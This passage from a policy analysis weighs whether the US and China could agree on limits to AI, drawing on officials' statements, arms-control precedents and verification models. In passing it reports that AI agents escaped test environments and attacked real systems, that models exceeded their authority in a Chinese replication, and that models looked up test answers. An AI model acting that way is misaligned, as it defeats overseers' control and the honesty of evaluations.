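It is still only one of nearly thirty risks the framework covers. Sheehan and Singer say that control over politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules so far, and they do not expect that to change. The framework's proposals on open models are also limited. The drafters warn that criminals will find it easier to build malicious models from published ones, but propose only that developers assess the flaws more carefully.

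On 1 September, less than two weeks before Chen's article, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, listed five dangers from AI. According to Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), she said that an extreme risk of loss of control had begun to appear, and described the summer's break-ins, in which agents escaped their test environments and attacked real systems. Her fifth danger was "technological hegemony". She said that some countries, which she did not name, restrict exports and publish false test reports to smear other countries' models. A regulator who believes this will not readily accept an American laboratory's warning about a Chinese system.

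In public, then, three Chinese officials gave three rather different lists within two months.

| Danger | Xi, 17 July | Wang Lihong, 1 September | Chen Yixin, 13 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI escaping human control | Yes, in general terms | Yes, as an extreme risk | Not listed |
| False or harmful content | Only as misuse in general | Yes | Yes, at the top |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
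| Lost jobs | Not mentioned | Yes | Not listed |
| Foreign restrictions on technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The only danger all three clearly name is, in effect, American policy. The other differences probably have a lot to do with who was speaking. Chen's ministry catches spies and Wang's agency regulates software, so each would notice different things even if they privately agreed. They also have no obvious quarrel, since the Cyberspace Administration's own magazine published Chen.

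A week after Xi's speech, the website of *Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal, ran an article that accepts the risk of AI getting out of control and blames the American habit of letting the market decide. Zhong (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), retells the Hugging Face break-in accurately and offers it as proof that the American approach is at fault. It also explains the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the planet into paperclips, and cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of completely losing control. All the experts it cites on the likelihood of the danger, including the one sceptic, are Western.

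Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026), published in October, is the Chinese text closest to American safety research. In it, Hu Naying, who works on AI safety at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, writes that the incidents show a gap between what models can do and what restrains them, but do not prove that AI is generally out of control, let alone conscious. She also distinguishes between cases that newspapers tend to treat as the same. She writes that looking up public answers to a test is far less harmful than breaking into a working system, and that some of the tests were run without safeguards that ordinary users would have. Her institute repeated the experiments and found that some frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under certain conditions.

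That replication matters more than the text around it because a Chinese official who distrusts OpenAI's account of its own models can now ask a Chinese institute. Hu wants independent tests before developers release highly autonomous models, and she proposes that countries explore joint testing. But she is a deputy department head and ranks far below Chen.

### An American government of several minds

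Donald Trump says publicly that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In the week before Xi's visit, he called the growing concern about AI a hoax. He wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that made only China happy, and said that the only protection anyone needed from runaway AI was a strong and smart president. He had already rejected calls to slow down, arguing that regulation would give up ground to China.

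People who work for Trump have been less sure. Frontier models frightened parts of the administration enough that over the summer it dropped its opposition to federal rules and came to support a loose framework for how American companies release their most advanced systems. China already had something similar. But according to the Los Angeles Times, Trump's team was divided over whether to negotiate with Beijing at all. Senior officials doubted that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement, whereas the domestic framework does not depend on trusting China.

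In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders has gone much further with a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. ControlAI, a campaign group that advised him on it, wants Washington and Beijing to monitor each other so that neither builds AI that can keep improving itself. Its American director, Connor Leahy, thinks self-improvement is the most likely point of no return. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two governments have agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Trump prefers that name for AI in general, not only for the kind Sanders wants to ban.

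The heads of the leading companies sound more worried than the government that might regulate them. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI cut back his company's development, writing that no amount of American competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". One Anthropic researcher resigned over safety, and another put the chance that AI will "kill all humans" in the next decade at 10 percent.

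With the threshold model's illustrative numbers, a leading state that believed in a 10 percent risk would want mutual restraint and have no reason to cheat. A leading state that believed the risk was a hoax would refuse every limit. Some powerful Americans now hold the first belief and others hold the second, including the president, at least in public.

Even the worried executives do not necessarily want a bargain with China. Amodei coupled his slowdown with a warning that Chinese companies might pull ahead, and with support for keeping advanced chips from them. Days before the summit, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, said, "You cannot do safety from second place." Someone who believes this can want the United States to stay ahead precisely because they are very frightened of losing control of AI. Officials in Beijing may find it hard to distinguish this from an ordinary wish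 to win. Asked whether China's AI industry threatened the United States, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said such "threat narratives" and malicious competition would only make it harder for countries to regulate AI together.

### How much the two sides have in common

Siddiqui, Richardson and their colleagues have made the most systematic comparison of American and Chinese positions. They took an existing archive of AI governance documents, adapted its categories, and coded the texts for the risks each side names and the methods of governance it favours. Besides the shared concern about opaque and unreliable systems, they found strong or moderate agreement that many kinds of people and organisations should take part in governing AI, and that AI can itself improve safety.

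The method suits its purpose of finding topics that officials could discuss without arguing, but it is less useful for judging whether the two countries see a shared threat. Coding a document can show that its drafters named a danger, but not how likely they thought it was or whether they would give up anything to prevent it.

Reading the documents in their original languages matters because translation can change their meaning. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so a sentence about preventing accidents can look the same as one about keeping out spies. Official translators have to choose how to render it, and sometimes they change more than that one word. In English, Xi says that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". The Chinese version, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）* (Xi, 2026), says that China has always given development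 and *anquan* equal weight. Foreign readers therefore see Xi stressing safety without the balance against development that Chinese readers see.

Taken at face value, the statements of 2026 show a new concern about losing control of AI, both in official Chinese texts and in American political debate. But neither Trump nor Chen treats this as a danger that calls for limits. Both countries worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks, usually with the other in mind. Terrorists with AI-designed weapons are the closest thing to a common enemy, but they appear in Framework 2.0 and not in Chen's list. Chen worries most about political subversion through fake content. The closest Trump comes to this when he talks about AI is his charge that China is stirring up Americans against data centres. Each man suspects the other's country of turning his own citizens against him, which is an unlikely basis for a treaty.

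Public opinion does not closely match official positions. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83 percent of Chinese respondents agreed that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos's Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the country's population. The question is also about everyday products, so it measures general mood better than fear of catastrophe. Still, the results suggest that American voters might be more willing than their president to accept limits on AI, and that Chinese leaders face little public pressure to seek them.

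Russia fits the pattern of rivals who fear each other's AI more than AI itself. Nadibaidze and Miotto (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability is What States Make of It*, analysed how officials spoke about military AI in the United States from 2014 to 2023 and in Russia from 2017 to 2023. They argue that the technology's effect on stability depends partly on what policymakers believe about it and about their rivals' plans. Amid distrust and competition, each government had come to portray the other's AI capabilities as a threat. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, nine years before Trump said much the same. The two men agree that the leader in AI takes everything, but that belief pushes both countries towards racing.

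### What a statement is worth as evidence

When Xi says that the world must prevent loss of control, he may believe it. He may also be trying to look responsible to developing countries, to reassure Chinese citizens or to slow down the Americans. A state that is behind may welcome a pause even if it thinks AI is safe, so Beijing would probably call for caution whether or not it was afraid.

A rough calculation shows how little such an appeal should change anyone's mind. Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that China's leaders are seriously worried about loss of control. A worried leadership would give a speech like Xi's 90 percent of the time, and an unworried one 70 percent of the time, because the speech is useful anyway. After hearing it, the analyst should raise the estimate from 30 percent to about 36. If China instead made a real sacrifice, which a worried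 leadership would do half the time and an unworried one only 5 percent of the time, the estimate should rise from 30 percent to about 81. These numbers are invented, but with any reasonable ones a sacrifice would count for more than a speech.

The same doubt applies to Americans. A president who was privately anxious might still call the danger a hoax, to keep investors calm or to avoid looking eager before a negotiation. Trump agreed to begin talks on AI safety when he visited Beijing in the spring, and the September summit set up a dialogue on the technology's risks within days of his posts calling the danger a hoax. His posts are therefore a poor guide to what he will sign, though this doesn't show that he was secretly worried. Company leaders have mixed motives too, since restrictions on Chinese chips would protect their lead.

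Chen was writing for Chinese officials and regulators, so his article is less likely to have been meant mainly to impress foreign governments. But the extra monitoring and stricter security reviews he asked for would presumably give his own ministry more power, which gave him a reason to describe the threats as hostile and foreign. In the same week, the Foreign Ministry was accusing Americans of fearmongering about AI. The two messages are compatible if Beijing thinks that enemies with AI are dangerous and that talk of machines taking over is mostly an excuse to hold China back.

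Framework 2.0 is probably better evidence of what Chinese leaders fear than any of the speeches. Sheehan and Singer considered whether its drafters wrote it for foreigners. It has an official English translation and refers to Xi's global governance initiative, but the government released it at China's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, rather than at the United Nations a week later. The first version led to a draft plan for technical standards within four months. Ten days after the second came out, the same standards body began recruiting organisations to write a formal standard for grading AI risks. Standards cost companies money, and a government that only wanted to impress foreigners would not have needed them.

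Sheehan and Singer, however, judge that China still gives development more weight than risk, in both practice and rhetoric. The clearest sign is its openness with AI models. Xi encouraged open-source AI in the July speech, and Moonshot launched its powerful Kimi K3 model at about the same time. Making powerful models available to anyone would be a strange policy if Chinese leaders thought a catastrophe was close. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's forum, sees a rare chance for Beijing to make other countries depend on Chinese technology, though she also expects stricter testing before release.

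The timing of Chinese leaders' concern might in principle show whether it is sincere or tactical. Sincere concern should grow as models become more capable, while tactical concern should grow as China falls further behind. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group sees the first pattern. She says Chinese leaders treated the safety of large models as a distant matter while their own models lagged, and took it more seriously as those models approached the frontier. She leaves open whether the change is opportunistic. Kyle Chan described something closer to the second pattern, telling the Los Angeles Times that Beijing seems more willing to discuss an agreement as it appears to fall behind. Both could be right, because Chinese models can improve a great deal while American ones improve even faster, so the events of 2026 fit either explanation.

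### Chan, Remler and Gao on what Beijing wants

Chan gives the most hopeful of the expert readings. He says that China is growing more concerned about loss of control and is watching incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in very closely. He points out that the subject keeps appearing in speeches and official documents, and the sequence from the first framework to Hu's article supports him. He also reads Chen's article as a real change, because earlier warnings from Chinese agencies were about a particular product or flaw, while Chen describes a broad shift in the risks China faces. But the response Chan draws from the article is for China to move faster and use AI to repair its own weaknesses, so more alarm of that kind could lead to more AI.

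Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, accepts that the Chinese Communist Party would hate an uncontrollable AI that undermined its rule. But he thinks it is "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing would therefore want to negotiate a solution, especially when it believes it is at a disadvantage.

Remler's view makes sense if an agreement would freeze the American lead, even though a country that is behind usually has reason to want a race called off. Chen's complaint about monopoly suggests that Chinese officials would see an agreement that way. Enough fear could still lead Beijing to accept a freeze, so Remler's argument depends on how frightened Beijing is, which outsiders cannot measure.

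Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, is the most pessimistic. He told Kuo that Beijing was entering the talks with a view of AI safety shaped by rivalry rather than a shared humanitarian mission, and that it would never give up data sovereignty or political security for an international safety agreement. Chen's list supports his point about rivalry. But one article by a spy chief, whose job is to look for threats from rivals, is weak evidence that Beijing would never make that trade, and the Cyberspace Administration had a different emphasis the same month.

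The three disagree less than they seem to. Chan mainly describes what Chinese officials fear, Remler what they would do about it, and Gao what they would refuse to give up. A government could fear runaway AI, prefer to deal with it at home, and still sign an international agreement that doesn't affect its data or censorship. The dialogue that came out of the September summit requires so little that it is consistent with all three accounts. Beijing would give much stronger evidence of fear if it offered to give up something it would rather keep, such as the freedom of Chinese companies to publish their best models.

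## Domestic stability as a reason to agree and a reason to refuse

Domestic stability means the security of a country's political order. In official Chinese usage, that includes the Communist Party's hold on power, so officials in Beijing have to consider how an AI agreement would affect the party as well as the country.

Concern for domestic stability can lead a ruling party to accept or refuse limits on AI. The party has a reason to limit AI systems that nobody controls, because it can't control them either. But if it considers political speech a threat, it will want the agreement to restrict speech, which democracies reject. It may also refuse all foreign inspections, in case the inspectors help its enemies.

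### What a ruling party would want to limit

The Chinese Communist Party controls the army, the courts, the press and the largest companies, and does not tolerate rival centres of power. An AI system that could run a bank or a power grid against its operators' wishes would be a new kind of rival. American leaders would dislike it too, but they already expect to leave office one day, and the party does not. The Los Angeles Times observes that either country might build superintelligence to entrench its sovereignty and end up giving it up instead.

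Fear for domestic stability gives Beijing a strong reason to control Chinese developers, but it can do that without a treaty. It needs American consent only for limits on systems that Chinese regulators cannot reach, such as an agent that escapes from a laboratory in California. Chen Yixin's September article did not ask for limits on such systems.

The party also uses AI to stay in power. It relies on technology to censor the internet and watch its opponents, and on economic growth to keep everyone else content. A cap on computing power could interfere with all three. A ban on systems that copy themselves without human approval would interfere much less, because a program that escapes human control is not useful for censorship. Concern for stability therefore probably makes Beijing more willing to limit how independently AI can act than how capable it can be. But the two are hard to separate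 if companies make their models more capable by letting the models do the research.

### Two meanings of security in cyberspace

The closest precedent is the long negotiation over cyberspace, in which Russia and China asked for rules on "information security" and the United States wanted to talk about "cybersecurity".

Russia began the UN debate on information security in September 1998, when its foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, wrote to the secretary-general that information weapons might prove as destructive as weapons of mass destruction. That December the General Assembly adopted a mild version of the resolution he proposed, without a vote. The nonbinding resolution asked governments for their views on threats to information security and on whether the world needed international principles to deal with them.

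Russia and China used "information security" to cover both networks and the content they carried. The threats listed in their 2009 agreement with partners in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security group, included information that harmed another state's political system or its spiritual, moral and cultural environment. The United States used "cybersecurity" to mean protecting computers, networks and data from break-ins and damage. Both definitions covered a virus in a power station, but only the Russian and Chinese one covered a foreign website that accused a president of corruption.

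The United States also suspected Russia of trying to ban weapons in which America led. From 2005 to 2008 it cast the only vote against Russia's yearly resolution on the subject.

In September 2011 Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN a draft code of conduct. States that adopted it would promise not to use information technology for hostile acts, and to cooperate in curbing information that incited terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermined other countries' political, economic and social stability. Western governments saw the second promise as a licence for censorship. Even an American president who supported it could not have complied with it, because the First Amendment prevents the government from silencing citizens for criticising Beijing.

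The same four countries, joined by Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, submitted a revised code in January 2015. It replaced the general request to curb destabilising information with a promise not to use networks to interfere in other states' internal affairs or undermine their stability. This was a real change because the promise was aimed at governments more than at private speech. But the code still called for action against information that incited separatism or extremism, labels that Beijing applies to some peaceful critics. It would also have given China grounds to complain about American broadcasts to Tibet. Western governments did not accept this version either.

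In the summer of 2015, experts from twenty countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave on computer networks. Among other things, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, attack its computer emergency teams, or knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. The experts reached agreement largely by leaving aside the dispute about political content.

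In December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to follow the norms. That month hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The norms included no way to check for violations or punish them. In 2017 the next group of experts could not agree on how the law of self-defence applied to cyberattacks. Two UN groups endorsed the norms again in 2021.

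Even when the American and Russian governments both feared political subversion, they could not agree on a remedy. After Russia interfered in the 2016 election, Washington had its own reason to want foreign propaganda off the internet. In September 2020 Vladimir Putin proposed that the two countries guarantee not to interfere in each other's internal affairs, including elections. American officials dismissed the offer as cynical. They did not trust Putin to keep his word, and a broad promise could also have restricted American support for Russian democrats.

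AI makes this dispute harder to avoid because language models produce content. China already requires companies to label AI-generated material. Washington and Beijing might agree on labelling, or on helping each other trace a forged video of a president announcing a war. Neither measure would require them to agree on what people may say. But Chen's complaint about "political rumours" covers much more than forgeries, and a safety agreement that treated rumours as a danger would probably fail the same way the codes of conduct did.

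### The pledge on commercial theft

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also agreed to set up a hotline and regular ministerial talks on cybercrime.

The United States and China feared different things. Chinese hackers had stolen designs and business plans from American companies for years, and China had no comparable complaint about American theft for profit. Beijing worried instead that the sanctions Washington was preparing would spoil Xi's state visit. About two weeks before the visit, Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to settle the matter.

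The pledge also posed little risk to either government's security. It did not mention political content, require inspectors, or restrict ordinary espionage. Earlier that year, American officials had discovered that hackers they linked to China had taken the personnel records of about 21.5 million people from the US government, a theft the pledge would not have prohibited.

The best-known measurement of compliance came from the American security company FireEye, in *Red Line Drawn* (2016). The company tracked 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or working for Chinese interests, and found that their active break-ins fell from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016.

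But the pledge cannot have caused most of the decline, because the decline began in mid-2014. FireEye also credited Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hackers and earlier American pressure, including criminal charges against five Chinese officers. FireEye could count only the break-ins it found, so some groups may have become better at hiding. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported attempted break-ins at seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the pledge, starting the next day.

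By 2018 the improvement was fading. Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said in November that China was no longer keeping to the agreement. The next month American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against more than 45 technology companies and government agencies, and alleged that they had worked with the Ministry of State Security, which Chen now runs. China denied it. By then Washington had also imposed tariffs on a large share of Chinese goods, so Beijing had less to gain from complying.

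At best, the pledge contributed to a couple of quieter years. Still, it got further than either code of conduct, although the two governments wanted different things from it. It helped that neither government had to change how it dealt with critics at home, and that American companies could detect some of the cheating in their own networks. A similar AI agreement might forbid stealing models. American officials say they have found entities linked to China trying to steal or copy the most advanced ones, so the United States would have much to complain about, but Beijing would want something in return.

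### Inspectors in Saddam's palaces

An agreement that requires inspectors is harder for a nervous government to accept. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and sent inspectors to verify that it had. Iraq obstructed them for years. In 2003 the United States invaded, largely to end weapons programmes that Iraq had suspended by 1996. Iraq planned to restart them once sanctions ended, but until then it had no weapons to hide, and Saddam Hussein could apparently have saved himself by letting the inspectors confirm that.

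Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein could not safely give weapons inspectors full access. The United States was secretly helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had people in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The places inspectors most needed to see were also the ones where they could do Saddam the most harm. His palaces were large enough to hide serious weapons work, but he lived in them, and a visitor could learn how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing weapons programmes and protecting him.

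The record of obstruction supports this explanation. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to such sites. In captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, he and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime's internal security.

American leaders mostly took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it was hiding weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that the regime might fear for its survival. The leaders had some reason for suspicion, because Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme for years after the Gulf War, and outsiders learned of it only when Saddam's son-in-law defected. By 2002 American agencies had little direct evidence of current programmes, but this did not reassure them, because they expected Iraq to hide such programmes well.

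Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse them and there would have been no war. But American investigators later thought that Saddam had wanted Iran to go on fearing his weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject this explanation, though he could have had both motives. Some people in Washington also wanted to remove him whatever the inspectors found. Still, fear of exposing the palaces and the Special Security Office explains which visits Iraq blocked better than a general wish to look dangerous does.

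The threshold model illustrates how much such a fear can matter. In the original example, the follower preferred mutual restraint to a race at any level of risk. Suppose its leaders think inspections would bring a 10 percent chance of their own overthrow, and they consider overthrow as bad as the AI catastrophe. They would then want the deal only if they put the risk of that catastrophe above about 9.5 percent.

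Xi is in a far stronger position than Saddam was, and inspectors of an AI agreement would visit data centres, not his home. Even so, Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for any government that controls the press and conceals much of what it does. Inspectors might learn about corruption, economic trouble or discontent among officials that newspapers in a more open country would already have reported. China's AI companies also help enforce its censorship, so an inspector searching a model's training data for material on biological weapons might come across a list of forbidden political subjects.

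If Beijing refused such an inspection, Washington might decide that it was hiding a dangerous model, just as Washington decided that Iraq was hiding weapons. Beijing might suspect that an American who asked to see the data really wanted the list. Beijing could most easily accept agreements that avoid this problem by checking only things that reveal little about the party.

### How upheaval can help

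A government that feels insecure at home may refuse inspectors, but Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that political upheaval can also make agreement more likely. She has identified about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. Her count includes treaties that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, and agreements between countries on fairly good terms.

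For each agreement, Vaynman records how much information the parties had to give each other, from simple reports to inspections. She then tests whether pairs of adversaries were more likely to sign an agreement when one of them was going through "domestic political volatility", meaning significant political change that might alter its foreign policy. She counts changes of leader or cabinet, demonstrations, riots and strikes as volatility. In her dissertation, which covered 1816 to 2007, Vaynman (2014) found that leadership change and public unrest both made an agreement more likely, even after she controlled for other causes.

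Vaynman argues that upheaval makes rivals less sure of each other. A government that is certain its rival would cheat sees no point in negotiating. When the rival gets a new leader, the government may still expect cheating, but it now has enough doubt to make a deal worth trying, provided that inspectors would soon catch any cheating. Vaynman calls this "risking". When two governments already expect each other to hold back and rely on an informal understanding, upheaval makes them want it in writing, backed by modest reporting. She calls this "hedging".

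A government can have reason to risk a deal even if it thinks its rival will probably cheat. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a deal is worth 10 to the government if the rival complies. If the rival cheats, the government loses 3 with good inspections and 30 without them. If the government puts the chance of compliance at 10 percent, the deal with inspections has an expected value of −1.7. If a change of leader in the rival state raises that estimate to 30 percent, the expected value is 0.9 with inspections and −18 without them.

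Vaynman's main example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. On 10 September that year, Ronald Reagan's advisers met with him and argued about whether the Soviet Union's new leaders really meant to cooperate. Late in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had written memos about Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal and his party's losses in the midterm elections. Vaynman thinks these doubts on both sides probably helped to make the treaty possible. The treaty also had intrusive inspections, as her theory predicts for rivals who expect to be cheated.

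Her other cases involve quite different rivals:

| Agreement | Upheaval before it | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt and Israel, 1979 | Food riots in Egypt; a change of government in Israel | Recent enemies in war |
| India and Pakistan, 1999 | New leaders in both countries | A modest thaw |
| Iran and six powers, 2015 | Election of Hassan Rouhani as Iran's president | Strong powers against a weaker one |

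Iran also shows that upheaval can wreck an agreement. In 2009, after mass protests over a disputed election, Iranian negotiators provisionally agreed to send most of the country's enriched uranium abroad in exchange for reactor fuel. Iranian politicians, including some the protesters supported, attacked the plan, and it collapsed. Opponents of a weakened leader have as much reason to prevent a diplomatic success as the leader may have to seek one.

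Major negotiations also take years, which makes it hard to tell whether upheaval led to a treaty. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that they often span several changes of leadership and periods of both tension and calm, so some upheaval can usually be found before any treaty. Vaynman's comparison with years in which rivals signed nothing answers this well for the overall pattern, but it cannot prove that upheaval caused a particular agreement.

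If she is right, rivals need a reason to doubt their own pessimism before they begin negotiating, but they don't need a shared fear or even much trust. Washington has few such reasons now, because Xi has led China since 2012 and has no obvious successor. Most of the uncertainty comes from the American side.

### American voters and the data centres

A Gallup poll reported in WUWM's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) found that 71 percent of Americans opposed building data centres in their communities. Opinion turned quickly, according to Masley's *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (2026). In August 2025, a poll by the news site Heatmap found registered voters evenly split on having a data centre nearby. By the following May, 71 percent were against it and 21 percent in favour.

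Democrats won both houses of Congress in November's midterm elections. They also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia with candidates who had promised a hard line on data centres, PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports. The states where they replaced Republican governors hold 37 percent of America's planned data-centre capacity, according to *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (Jassem, 2026). Mint's *US midterms 2026* (2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, the new governor of Texas, had called for a halt to new projects until the state adopts tougher rules.

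Most of these voters were worried about electricity bills, water and noise. They were not asking for arms control, and a pause in Texas would not depend on China doing anything in return. A pause could still change what the two governments want from an agreement. In the threshold model, suppose local opposition slows American construction enough to cut the leader's chance of winning from 70 percent to 50. The United States would then prefer mutual restraint if the risk of catastrophe were above 2.4 percent, where previously the risk had to be above 5.2 percent. But China, which had wanted restraint at any level of risk, would now also want it only above 2.4 percent.

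A US administration that cannot get its data centres built might want to limit China's, just as the Pentagon wanted to limit Soviet missile defences before the ABM Treaty. But the Chinese government can see American election results, and it has little reason to make concessions in return for limits on American data centres that voters in Texas may impose anyway.

Fear of unemployment is widespread too. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 71 percent of Americans worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. But this fear is a limited basis for agreement, because a government that wants to protect jobs can tax automation, retrain workers or slow the use of AI in its own offices without its rival's agreement. If it fears that foreign competitors will undercut its more expensive workers, it may want the rival to slow down as well. China may not agree to that, because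 its workforce is shrinking and its leaders are eager to put AI into factories.

In the same poll, 77 percent worried that people could use AI to stir up political chaos. American voters therefore share a version of Chen's biggest fear, even though their constitution rules out most of his remedies.

### The charge that China is behind the opposition

Donald Trump has accused China of feeding domestic opposition to data centres and said that China "could not be happier" with the movement, according to Hindustan Times' *Upset About Data Centers?*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the worries about water use propaganda by America's adversaries. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had already claimed in May that some of the opposition came from "foreign-sourced dark money".

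There is some evidence of Chinese involvement in the backlash against data centres, but little that it made much difference. In June, OpenAI said it had banned a group of accounts, probably run by a private Chinese company for provincial governments, that had used ChatGPT to write posts against data centres. The operators pretended to be Americans worried about electricity costs. Few people noticed the posts, and Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of such campaigns, told reporters that the debate already existed. Masley adds that Chinese state media have covered data centres unfavourably, and that a billionaire sympathetic to the Communist Party has funded fringe groups that campaign against them. These groups helped block projects in one or two places, which cannot explain a national swing of opinion. Experts interviewed for Semafor's *China has a growing role in US tech discourse*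 also thought it far-fetched that foreigners had started the backlash.

Some people making the charge have money at stake. The investor Kevin O'Leary accused two Utah organisations of working for the Chinese government after residents opposed his data centre there, which was to be about twice the size of Manhattan.

The accusation matters for arms control even if it is mostly wrong. A president who believes that China is paying Americans to oppose data centres will suspect that any proposal to slow down AI, even one from his own officials, serves Chinese interests. Chen suspects foreigners of much the same thing, so he and Trump might both welcome a promise by each country to stay out of the other's politics. But such a promise would revive the old arguments over "information security", and neither government could easily prove that the other was behind an angry post.

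### Bargaining with a divided Washington

After the midterms Trump sounded more willing to accept limits. On 20 November he said he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI because it might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. He also promised to keep promoting data centres and to penalise American companies that built them abroad. The election may have encouraged him to seek a deal, but he had other reasons, including a series of technology failures that had just led him to replace his cyber director.

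Beijing has to decide which US officials to deal with. Lutnick favours selling chips to China, while the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, is more hawkish. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says Chinese officials blame these divisions for the latest export controls, which gives them a reason to stay close to the president. Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump has only two years left in office.

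On Vaynman's account, doubt about who will govern America could lead Beijing to want written commitments while the American president is friendly, or to wait for a better offer. Her theory fits the present talks imperfectly, because rivals this suspicious should insist on intrusive checks. Neither has agreed to any so far, most likely because they have not yet promised anything worth cheating on.

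A formal treaty would also need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. *The Ratification Premium* finds that dovish American leaders partly offset cuts under arms control treaties by building up weapons the treaties do not cover. To win support for New START in 2010, for example, Obama promised to spend more than $80 billion over ten years on the nuclear weapons complex. A president seeking Senate approval for limits on AI might have to promise more military spending on the kinds of AI the treaty did not cover. Beijing would then have to judge whether the treaty and the spending together made China any safer.

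## Checking compliance when the sides disagree about the danger

A government that fears a technology has its own reason to comply with a limit on it, but a government without that fear will comply only if it expects its rival to catch it cheating. So the less the two sides agree about the danger, the more they depend on verification.

The threshold model shows roughly how much more likely timely discovery must be when the follower is less worried about catastrophe. Suppose both states have agreed to hold back, and the follower is tempted to race in secret. If the leader finds out in time, it starts racing too, and the follower is back in the race it expected to lose. With the original numbers, a follower that puts the risk of catastrophe at 7 percent will comply if it sees more than an 11 percent chance of timely discovery, but one that puts the risk at 1 percent will comply only if it sees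 a chance above 83 percent.

Disagreement also makes inspections harder to accept. A government that thinks loss of control is a fantasy will suspect that its rival wants to visit its data centres to spy.

### Coe and Vaynman's two requirements

Coe and Vaynman ask why arms control is so rare when arms races are so expensive. Fear of cheating can't explain it by itself, because a state that means to comply with a limit could prove it by letting inspectors look around. They argue that arms control is rare because inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating.

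In one model of arms control, one state may secretly arm while another watches it. To meet the transparency requirement, a deal must make the watching state likely enough to detect cheating that the other state is better off complying. To meet the security requirement, what the watching state learns must not help it so much in a war or an arms race that it would rather use the information than keep the deal. Monitoring intrusive enough to meet the first requirement may violate the second, a problem called the transparency-security trade-off.

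Some deals need no inspectors, because satellites, spies and intercepted messages are enough. In each period, the arming state can pay a cost k to make a secret attempt at new weapons. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and then everyone can see the result. If it fails, the other state still detects it with probability τ. A deal without inspections is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

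N is what the arming state can expect once it has the weapons, and P is what it can expect if the deal collapses before it has them. S is the total the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, and δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the most the arming state can lose by cheating, multiplied by the chance of detection. The right side is what it expects to gain, minus the cost of trying.

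Suppose S is 4, N − P is 8, k is 0.2 and δ is 0.95. The watching state then needs to detect about 18 percent of failed attempts if each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, and about 58 percent if each has a 40 percent chance. A state has to watch its rival more closely when the rival's cheating could succeed sooner.

When outside monitoring falls short, the arming state can let inspectors in. The same condition then applies with a higher τ, although S and P may change if the inspecting state would punish cheating by exploiting what it has learned. The deal must also satisfy a second condition:

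1 + δE + δ[λN + (1 − λ)P] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

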